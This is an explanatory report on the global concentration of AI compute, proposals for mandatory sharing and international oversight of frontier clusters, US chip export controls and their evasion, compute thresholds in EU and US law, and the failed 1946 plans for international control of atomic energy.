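# Mandatory sharing of advanced AI and international oversight of frontier computing clusters

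## What is concentrated, and what the two remedies would change

Developers train an advanced AI model on many thousands of specialised chips that work together for months, then use more chips to run it for users. The processing power of these chips is called "compute". Most of the world's compute is in the United States, with a much smaller share in China and little anywhere else. The companies that build the most capable models are also mainly in these two countries.

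Researchers and some governments have proposed two remedies for this concentration. One would require the leaders to share the use of their models, the models themselves, the methods behind them or their computing power. The other would have several governments oversee the largest groups of linked AI chips, known as frontier clusters. Some proposals combine the two, with sharing as the reward for accepting oversight.

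"Mandatory capability sharing" describes several such proposals. No single treaty or law goes by that name, and the proposals differ on what the leaders would have to share, with whom, and who would enforce it.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that countries without a leading AI developer face risks whether or not they buy AI from abroad. A country that buys American or Chinese AI can lose access or get worse service whenever the supplier decides, foreign organizations handle its data, and foreign designers choose the values built into the system. A country that holds back to avoid these risks may fall behind in productivity, science and military strength. The blueprint, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is addressed to "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that lack a frontier developer but could pool resources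 to build one.

### How compute divides between countries

Abecassis and colleagues put the United States' share of world AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. Their figures come from a May 2025 count by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips and data centres. Such counts add up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. The blueprint's chart shows 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined.

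Those numbers come from a sample that adds up to about 1.4 million, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. The Chinese figures are especially uncertain. The US Federal Reserve (2026), which also used Epoch AI's data, treated them as lower bounds because so little about China's computing infrastructure is public.

A newer estimate uses a different method, based on customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, a late step in manufacture, so the records give a good idea of where they end up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calculated in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The gap seems to be widening. The American share of newly acquired compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成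 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models, partly because of US export controls.

A comparison of sites is more up to date than the 5% figure for Europe. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less compute than one Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI developer Anthropic. It also found no large publicly known concentration of working AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

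Two data centres illustrate the distance between the two leaders. In November 2026 Epoch AI compared Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 81,000 H100-equivalents drawing 170 megawatts, and its *Colossus 2* lists 1,112,000 drawing 946 megawatts. Horinger therefore has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity but uses 18% as much power. Colossus 2 gets roughly two and a half times as much compute from each megawatt, a gap that more electricity alone would not close.

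Estimates of the overall American compute lead over China vary. The blueprint's shares give a ratio of 5 to 1 and the customs data about 7 to 1, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at 9 to 1. Parrack explains that the ratio matters because more compute lets a developer run more experiments at once and use more AI systems as researchers. Research speed rises less than compute does, because research can't be split perfectly into parallel tasks. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese rival would do research about 1.9 times as fast. For ordinary use, however, nine times the compute can run roughly nine times as many AI workers.

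All these figures assume that compute belongs to the country where it officially went, which is often wrong for China. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that almost half of the compute available to China consists of smuggled chips and chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips amounted to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute.

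### Between states, between companies, and inside them

Country shares measure only concentration between states. Compute is also concentrated among companies, though the companies that own it are not always the ones that use it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But much of it runs advertising systems or is leased to other firms, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use.

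Compute is less concentrated when counted by use, at least for now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) covers the five developers with the most compute: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the AI labs inside Google and Meta. Together they probably used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025, with OpenAI alone using 10% to 15%. These estimates are tentative, and the shares could change quickly. If two developers together had a fifth of world compute and their share grew by a third each year, they would have about 80% within five years.

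Compute is also unevenly divided between companies and universities. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter article about the blueprint, notes that academics often lack the compute that company labs use routinely, even in countries that have plenty. A rule that moved compute from America to France, for example, could leave French academics no better off.

The third kind is concentration within a company or a government, meaning how few people can decide what a model is for, who gets it and what instructions it follows. Chip counts don't measure this, because they don't record whether a cluster's owner answers to a parliament, a board or nobody.

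A measure can reduce one kind of concentration and increase another. Suppose five mid-sized countries each plan to back their own AI developer, then pool their money and chips in a single project, as the blueprint recommends. If the project works, the five countries join the United States and China at the frontier, and concentration between states falls. But there is one developer instead of five, and whoever runs it holds more power than any of the five directors would have had. Abecassis and colleagues expect separate national projects to stay behind the frontier, so that merging them gives up little, and they want the members to govern the project collectively. That is a reasonable answer if they are right about the national projects, but if even two of the five would have caught up, the merger leaves at least one fewer developer at the frontier.

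### What the leaders could share

Three terms need explaining first. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever has them can copy and run the model. Algorithms, in this debate, are the methods, code and training recipes that turn compute and data into a capable model. Joint ownership means a stake in the developer itself. The forms of sharing run roughly from least to most:

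| What the leader gives | What the recipient can do with it | Can the leader take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid access to a model | Send requests to it on the provider's terms | Yes, at any time |
| Access for named bodies | The same, for chosen universities, testers or governments, perhaps on special terms | Yes |
| Compute | Train and run its own models on someone else's chips | Yes, by ending the arrangement |
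| Algorithms | Build a similar model, given enough compute and data | No |
| Weights | Run, copy and alter the model, given enough chips | No |
| Joint ownership | Help decide what to build and who may use it | Only by breaking up the partnership |

The order in the middle is approximate, because a country with idle chips and few experts would gain more from algorithms than from compute, while a country with good researchers and no chips would gain more from compute. The last column probably matters more to a government whose agreement is needed. The leader keeps control of access and compute, so it can offer them on conditions and withdraw them if the recipient breaks those conditions. It can set terms for algorithms and weights only before it shares them.

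Companies already share compute by contract, even with rivals. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, around 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Lending a frontier cluster to a competitor is therefore technically manageable. The price is some indication of what owners would give up under a mandatory scheme.

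Some companies release weights voluntarily, but Abecassis and colleagues doubt that this makes compulsion unnecessary. In late 2025 they estimated that these open models lagged closed ones by more than six months, or about three months for certain capabilities. They expect the lag to grow because security agencies will press companies not to release models that others could turn into weapons. Licences can also limit use. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, rules out most military applications. The security worry is stronger for any rule that compels release, since the most capable models are the ones that other countries most want and that a government has most reason to hold back.

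### Degrees of oversight

Oversight can range from reporting, through inspection and the power to stop a training run, to joint control. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes techniques that fit most of this range. Verification means one party checking that another is keeping an agreement, without having to take the other's word.

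With reporting, developers tell a government or an international body what they have and what they plan. They can leave things out, so one fix in the brief also involves the companies that rent out chips. A developer gives notice before it trains a highly capable model, and the chip company confirms the notice before it provides a large amount of compute.

For inspection, outside auditors can visit sites and examine records, or the parties can attach instruments to the hardware. Tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the links between chips would show how much energy the chips use and how they communicate, but not what they are computing. Future chips might be able to confirm more. The experts the board cites disagree widely about hardware that rival states could rely on. Optimists think it could take tens of millions of dollars and two years to reach production at scale, while pessimists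 think it is impossible.

An authority with the power to stop a run can refuse permission beforehand or halt the run after it starts. The notice scheme becomes this kind of licensing system once chip providers must turn away unregistered developers. Under joint control, no party can use the cluster alone. The closest arrangement in the brief is a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, which the board suggests using for sensitive checks.

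Each further step in oversight exposes more information. Even a cluster's location and size can be strategically valuable, and the board expects governments to resist disclosure for that reason. Oversight alone also doesn't reduce concentration. If foreign inspectors visited Colossus 2 every week, the United States would still have its 72%, but the owners could do less there unnoticed or without consent. Sharing, by contrast, gives more people access to advanced AI. Unless the leaders keep the hardware in their own buildings, it also gives inspectors more sites to monitor.

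### Why the proposals start from compute

An agreement could cover data, algorithms, researchers or finished models, but most proposals start from compute, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons. Frontier models need compute, in amounts that have doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Large clusters are easy to notice. Chips are physical objects, so a government can withhold them, whereas anyone can copy a file. Chips and their operations can be counted, so an agreement can set numerical limits on them. Very few firms are involved, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

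Clusters are conspicuous enough that Epoch AI could follow the growth of Huawei's Horinger site without needing access to it. In March 2026, satellite images showed cooling towers on one of the buildings but no water vapour above them, and a crane still overhead, so the analysts judged that the building was not yet working at full capacity. By May the fans were turning and cars were parked in front, and the analysts counted it as operational. They then estimated its compute from the cooling equipment, company statements and what they knew of the chips.

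The method works less well for smaller sites. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI estimated that its data covered only 26% of world AI compute in March 2026. It had looked for the largest sites first and thinks it unlikely that it missed many bigger ones. This is somewhat reassuring for rules aimed at the very largest clusters, but much less so if the concern is a covert project, meaning AI development that a party hides from inspectors, spread over many ordinary-looking buildings.

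Withholding chips has proved harder than the theory suggests. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that, despite American controls, smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two leading clusters of early 2026. Developers can also rent chips in a country that has not signed up.

The number of chips is also only a rough guide to capability. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), thanks to careful selection of training data and similar methods. A few benchmarks are a narrow test, and the largest clusters still produce the strongest models. But if methods keep improving like this, a fixed limit on chips will allow more capable models every year, and inspectors will have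 to check smaller and smaller sites to enforce the same limit on capability.

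## Existing rules: chip export controls and compute reporting

Governments already regulate AI through compute in two ways. The United States controls which foreign companies can buy or rent advanced chips. The European Union and some American states place duties on developers whose models take more than a set amount of compute to train.

The export controls matter more for concentration. They are meant to keep Chinese AI companies behind American ones, so any agreement requiring the United States to share compute with China would have to reverse them at least partly.

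### Chip controls from 2022 to 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export controls and issues the licences. On 7 October 2022 it restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and some equipment for making chips. The American rules also apply to chips made abroad, because TSMC and other foreign manufacturers use American technology. For the most advanced items, BIS usually applies a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses a licence unless the applicant shows a strong reason to grant one.

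The first limits still allowed exports of slightly weaker chips. Nvidia designed two models for China, the H800 and later the H20, to fall just below the thresholds in force at the time. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn’t About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* cites estimates that about a million Nvidia chips, mostly these two models, reached China legally in 2024. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips that year.

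BIS tightened the rules twice. In October 2023 it changed the technical limits and began to require a licence for sales to any company headquartered in a restricted country, wherever the chips were going (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). A Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor, with a presumption that licences for Chinese buyers would be denied (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). China can't yet make this memory at scale, so the 2024 rule limits how many AI chips Huawei can finish.

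### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere and sorted the world into three tiers:

- The top tier, which included Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and much of Western Europe, could buy with few restrictions. Buyers had to promise not to pass the chips on to other countries, or to rent them out there, as the legal news site JD Supra reported.
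- The middle tier covered most other countries, among them India, Poland and Switzerland. Each had a ceiling of roughly 50,000 H100s' worth of chips through 2027, with more for companies that met American security standards.
- The bottom tier, which included China and Russia, remained almost entirely cut off.

The rule also restricted exports of model weights for the first time. It covered closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than about 10^26 operations.

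The export control rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came closer than any other government measure to a worldwide system for allocating compute. BIS aimed to give those willing to accept safety and security conditions access to the best American models and large clusters, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Some sharing proposals also offer access in exchange for accepting conditions, but under this rule one government would have written the conditions, decided who met them and kept the power to change them.

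Companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The formal repeal did not come until November 2026, and it also deleted the export category for model weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States therefore controls the export of chips much more tightly than the export of AI models trained on them.

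### Selling restricted chips to China

American policy on direct chip sales to China changed direction several times in 2025. In April the administration banned exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, which Chinese companies used mainly for inference (running finished models). That summer it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that China could also buy the H200, a considerably more powerful chip.

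BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026, replacing the presumption of denial for chips up to the H200's level with case-by-case review. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* sets out the conditions. The exporter must provide evidence that the computing power going to China will be no more than half of what goes to customers in the United States. It must also confirm that no military user will get the chips, and list the remote users in China and other restricted countries. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

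The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, which would give Chinese labs about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture itself in 2026. In its model, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on how many chips China bought and what number format the newer American chips used. The rule doesn't allow unrestricted sales, so the real effect should be smaller. Even so, the size of the American lead depends at least as much on US licensing decisions as on the chips Huawei can build.

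### Renting chips abroad: the rule of November 2026

Until recently a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore install Nvidia chips and rent out their computing power to a Chinese developer.

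This gap may have been partly deliberate. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that open cloud access let the US government see what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American technology, and left Washington with access it could restrict later. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close the gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May, when Anthropic described the vote in its paper on AI leadership, *2028* (2026).

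The administration then acted without Congress. Its rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence in these cases:

- Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or moves them between or within foreign countries, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" compute to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered there.
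- The owner or operator of a foreign data centre needs a licence if it starts to supply such a customer later, even if the chips first arrived for another purpose.
- A data centre that already had such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to keep serving them. Otherwise it faces limits on future chip purchases.
- Anyone who ships advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil needs a licence unless the buyer is an American company or belongs to one. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of smuggling there unusually high.

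BIS will decide applications from data centres with Chinese customers case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media or products in an online shop.

"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, less than a thousandth of Colossus 2. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, judges that this covers almost any AI data centre. Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between buildings, because it applies to all sites networked to work as one. A customer could still rent a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected companies, which would be quite practical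 for running a large model, though awkward for training one.

The rules have a bigger gap inside the United States itself. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out before the new rule that selling chips to a company operating there is not an export. BIS therefore has limited means of stopping an American data centre from renting to Chinese customers.

In the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security also warns other governments that tolerating evasion may lead to measures including import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips. American controls initially covered exports to China, but they now also affect which customers a Brazilian or Thai company may accept.

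### Compute thresholds in domestic law

Domestic laws place extra duties on developers who train a model using more than a set total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Legislators chose compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

| Rule | Threshold | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft |
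| US executive order of October 2023, revoked January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the US government |
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a safety report with each new model and tell the state about critical incidents; the largest companies must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks |
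| New York's RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | Duties close to California's for the largest companies, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents |

The European threshold is ten times lower, and European regulators have more power once a model crosses it. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach 10^25 FLOP, and may argue that the model is not dangerous despite its size. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model to evaluate it, fine the developer and, if necessary, have the model withdrawn from the European market. These powers apply to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe. Through the EU, many governments therefore already oversee foreign developers jointly, but only as a condition of selling to Europeans. The EU has no power over a model that a company trains in Texas and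 uses only in its own offices.

Unlike the surviving laws, the revoked American order also required owners of very large clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at the precision then usual for training. An international register of frontier clusters would need the same information. The US federal government now relies mainly on voluntary commitments, such as the White House Accord that leading companies signed in September 2026.

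If a Chinese company rented 760 H100s, just under the export limit, it could run them at about 40% of their rated speed, which is typical for a large training run. By a rough calculation, it would need about a year to reach Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach the 10^26 threshold. Colossus 2, at the same efficiency, could reach 10^26 in under three days. American rules thus make it hard for a Chinese company to rent, in one place, even a small fraction of the computing power an American company can use at home with no duty beyond testing and disclosure.

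Fixed thresholds have the same weakness as fixed limits on chips: as training methods improve, dangerous models could fall below the line.

### What the export controls have achieved

China has much less compute than it would like. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, compared with about 20 million that the leading chip designers have sold worldwide. The estimate includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* leaves out smuggled chips and puts Chinese ownership at just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. The export controls probably don't explain all of the shortfall. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan listed limited capital alongside limited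 compute among the constraints on Chinese AI companies.

The same estimates show how much compute gets around the rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) bases the low end of its smuggling estimate, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, on indictments and investigative reports. Even this low estimate is equal to about a quarter of the compute China had acquired from legal purchases and its own factories. Epoch AI also considers a gap in trade statistics consistent with smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In one case, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers.

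Renting compute abroad was the other main route. Garcia Herrero cites an Institute for Progress estimate that it made up 23% of China's total compute in 2026 and could have reached 32% in 2027. About two thirds of this overseas demand was for data centres in Southeast Asia. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, trained their flagship models there on chips they could not legally import.

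Chinese factories have not filled the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites a comparison that puts Huawei at 1% to 2% of all American production. Garcia Herrero puts the performance of two leading Chinese chips 55% to 75% below that of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 design. Production is also limited because Chinese AI chips compete with phone and car chips for capacity at SMIC, the country's main advanced manufacturer.

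Yet Chinese models are much closer to American ones than one would expect from these numbers. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated the American lead to be "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. It attributes the closeness to Chinese researchers' talent, their access to smuggled and rented chips, and distillation (training a model on the answers of a more capable one). Critics of the controls give more weight to Chinese engineering and see the strength of DeepSeek's models since late 2024 as a sign that limits on chips don't stop good developers. Both explanations are probably partly right, and it's hard to separate them while so much compute gets past the controls.

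The remote-access rule should help separate them because it removes one of the main routes. Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, has missed its November date for a new flagship model, which may now come in 2027.

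This evidence is fairly weak so far. The sources are anonymous, and Moonshot's estimate assumes a total loss of access, although BIS may grant licences and existing contracts can run until February. Z.AI's delay began before the rule, and one of the sources blames it partly on better defences against distillation. Z.AI has since released a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size. But if Moonshot is right, each missed release would leave it about half a year further behind, a large effect given that the whole gap is several months.

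Other countries are already bearing some of the cost. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Garcia Herrero estimates that at least 32% of working data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China. Local banks are the largest known lenders to the region's data centres, so they would bear part of the loss if Chinese tenants left and were not replaced.

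### The case for keeping a lead

Anthropic gives the fullest argument for stronger controls. It expects AI to become powerful enough within a few years to shift the balance of power between states. It also fears that authoritarian rulers, who have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish their own populations, could use AI to do that work instead. Anthropic therefore wants democracies to reach the most powerful systems well before the Chinese Communist Party does.

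Compute is central to this plan because Anthropic thinks an advantage in it grows over time. More compute allows more experiments, which lead to better methods, and better models help design their successors. Anthropic believes that if the United States blocks smuggling, overseas rental and distillation, the country could establish a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. American developers could use some of that time to test their models properly, whereas a close race would push companies on both sides to release early and make governments reluctant to regulate.

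Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since the policy would weaken its Chinese competitors. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the claim that a long lead would make American companies more careful deserves some scepticism. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI, Google and others in the United States, and a lead over China would not slow that competition.

Some of the safety evidence is stronger. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When the US government's AI evaluation centre tested models using a common method of getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These results suggest that it matters who leads, at least while these differences last.

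Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy make a related case, but with a larger role for other democracies. They argue that even the United States can't build the world's AI infrastructure alone, because its electricity grid, permit rules and local opposition will slow construction. In their financial model, speed matters more than cheap power or tax breaks. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. With such a delay, the United States would fall behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India in their ranking of places to build. They therefore want a coalition of democracies to pool sites, power, capital and supply chains.

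This version would spread compute among more countries while keeping China behind. But a Finnish data centre full of Anthropic's chips would give Finland tax revenue and some leverage, not a frontier model of its own. The coalition would make power less concentrated among states only if its members got a say in how companies use the clusters, or a share of the compute.

### The case against, and the replies

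The Cairo Review's mid-2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the controls have done more harm than good. Among its complaints is that the United States wrote the rules alone and applied them to foreign companies, which drew Japan and the Netherlands, two important makers of chip equipment, into a dispute they had not chosen. The essay puts the cost to the chip industry in the hundreds of billions of dollars. China retaliated by limiting exports of rare earths and other minerals.

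Supporters answer that the controls protect something allies built together, since Japanese, Korean, Taiwanese and Dutch companies all help to make advanced chips. That gives those countries good reason to want a common policy, but it doesn't show that they agreed to this one. The November rule, with its threats against countries that tolerate evasion, makes the complaint stronger than it was in 2025. Retaliation also remains a risk. Garcia Herrero notes that the trade truce between the two countries ends on 10 January 2027 and that China still dominates the supply of rare earths.

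The controls are also designed to keep computing power concentrated. The AI Diffusion Rule would have set a fixed cap on the chips most countries could buy, and the H200 rule limits China's purchases to half of what Americans buy. The Cairo Review essay adds that the race encourages American developers to keep their best models private and work closely with their own government, which leaves even allies unsure how far AI has advanced.

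Anthropic accepts the first part of this because it wants a large American lead. It recommends exporting American chips and models to other countries. Most governments would then have paid access, which would give them many of AI's benefits, but the supplier or the US government could withdraw it. This may be acceptable to a country that mainly fears Chinese dominance, but it is a poor answer for one that fears depending on anybody.

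Critics also argue that the controls push China to build its own chips. According to Chan, Huawei is trying to make nearly every part of the supply chain inside the country. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before 2022. This shows that China already wanted its own industry, but the controls may still have added to the effort.

The production figures support Anthropic's side better. Chinese developers would buy more domestic chips, but Huawei can't make many more without better equipment and more memory, and the controls restrict both. Selling American chips to China might not keep it dependent on them. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that imports would slow the country's push for self-sufficiency. For the next few years, the controls probably deprive China of far more compute than they prompt it to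 produce. Over ten or fifteen years, the added production could exceed the loss, which matters for any agreement meant to last that long.

The hardest disagreement is about safety. The Cairo Review essay holds that no worldwide safety rules can work without China, and that China won't join a system built by a country trying to hold it back. It also warns that a government might attack data centres if it thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, or that Beijing might move against Taiwan, the home of TSMC. Anthropic, by contrast, thinks China will be most willing to cooperate when it is clearly behind.

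Neither side has much direct evidence. A weaker party has more reason to bargain, but only if the stronger one offers it something. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on safety, yet all three of its policy recommendations would extend the American lead, and none would trade part of that lead for limits that both countries accept. If China expects to stay behind no matter what it agrees to, it has little reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

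## Earlier attempts at compelled sharing: atomic energy, deep-sea mining and the Bell patents

In 1946 the United States was ahead in a dangerous technology, atomic energy, and wanted the Soviet Union to accept inspection, so it had to decide what to give up in return, and when. It now has a similar bargaining problem with China over AI. The 1946 plan failed, and governments and courts have since tried narrower forms of compelled sharing, covering nuclear power, deep-sea mining equipment, telephone patents and, most recently, Google's search data.

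### The American plans for atomic energy

In January 1946 the US State Department set up a committee on the international control of atomic energy. Its technical advisers included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out the advisers' plan. It is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the two officials who led the work.

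The advisers thought inspection alone would not be enough. They proposed a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, which would own every uranium mine and every plant able to make bomb material. Countries could run ordinary power stations under its licence. Ownership would also make inspection simpler, because it would be illegal for anyone else to run a dangerous plant, and inspectors would not need to establish what the plant was for.

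The authority would spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would have clear warning and plants on their own soil to fall back on.

The sensitive question was the order in which the United States would give up its atomic knowledge and assets. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reproduces the advisers' chapter on this transition. They fixed only the first step, in which the authority would find and control the world's uranium and thorium, and left the rest to negotiators. The United States would release its knowledge in stages, starting with enough theory for other delegations to understand the proposal, then practical knowledge as the authority needed it. Information about weapons could wait until last. American factories, stockpiles and bombs would pass out of national control over a period of years.

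The advisers admitted that a country acting in bad faith could use the early disclosures to speed up its own bomb, perhaps by a year or so, perhaps hardly at all. They accepted this risk because they expected the American monopoly to end within five to twenty years anyway. If the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still be ahead and have plants on its own soil. A leader in AI could make a similar calculation, since it couldn't take back algorithms it had shared, but its clusters would stay where they are.

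Bernard Baruch, a financier and the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, changed the plan before he presented it on 14 June 1946. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) has the text of his speech. He wanted guaranteed punishment for violations, and to stop the five permanent members of the UN Security Council from using their veto to escape it. He argued that there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with his own plan.

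| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants able to make bomb material | The authority owns and runs them | The authority owns or manages them | No international ownership |
| Mining and refining | The authority does it | Mostly private companies, under licence and inspection | No international control |
| Penalties | Left open | Agreed in advance, with no veto | Set by each country's own laws, and the veto stays |
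| American bombs | Given up in stages, on a timetable to be negotiated | Given up once the controls work | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

### Why the Soviet Union refused

The order of steps in Baruch's plan favored the United States. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to a uranium survey at the start, while the Americans kept their bombs until an adequate system was running. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have abandoned the process partway through after giving up very little. Gromyko's plan reversed the order, so the United States would have taken the early risk by giving up its bombs first.

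The two governments argued most openly about the Security Council veto. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that the veto mattered much, because if a great power broke the agreement, the only real sanction would have been the threat of war, whatever the voting rules were.

Documents from Stalin's files suggest that he would have refused in any case. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, he had started a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and he wanted to deny the United States any political gain from being the only country with one. Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The Soviet position did move a little after a scientific adviser warned that the delegation seemed to oppose any verification. Stalin then approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where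 the Soviet Union had a veto.

The commission adopted Baruch's proposals in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals went no further because the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council. Neither side had slowed its work on nuclear weapons during the talks. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test.

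Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough causes for the failure. The Americans had also lost hope by the middle of 1946 and were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The episode is therefore poor evidence on whether a fairer order of steps would have worked. It does show that the order can make a generous offer worth little. The United States offered to hand over its whole atomic industry, but a Soviet negotiator could count on only the survey.

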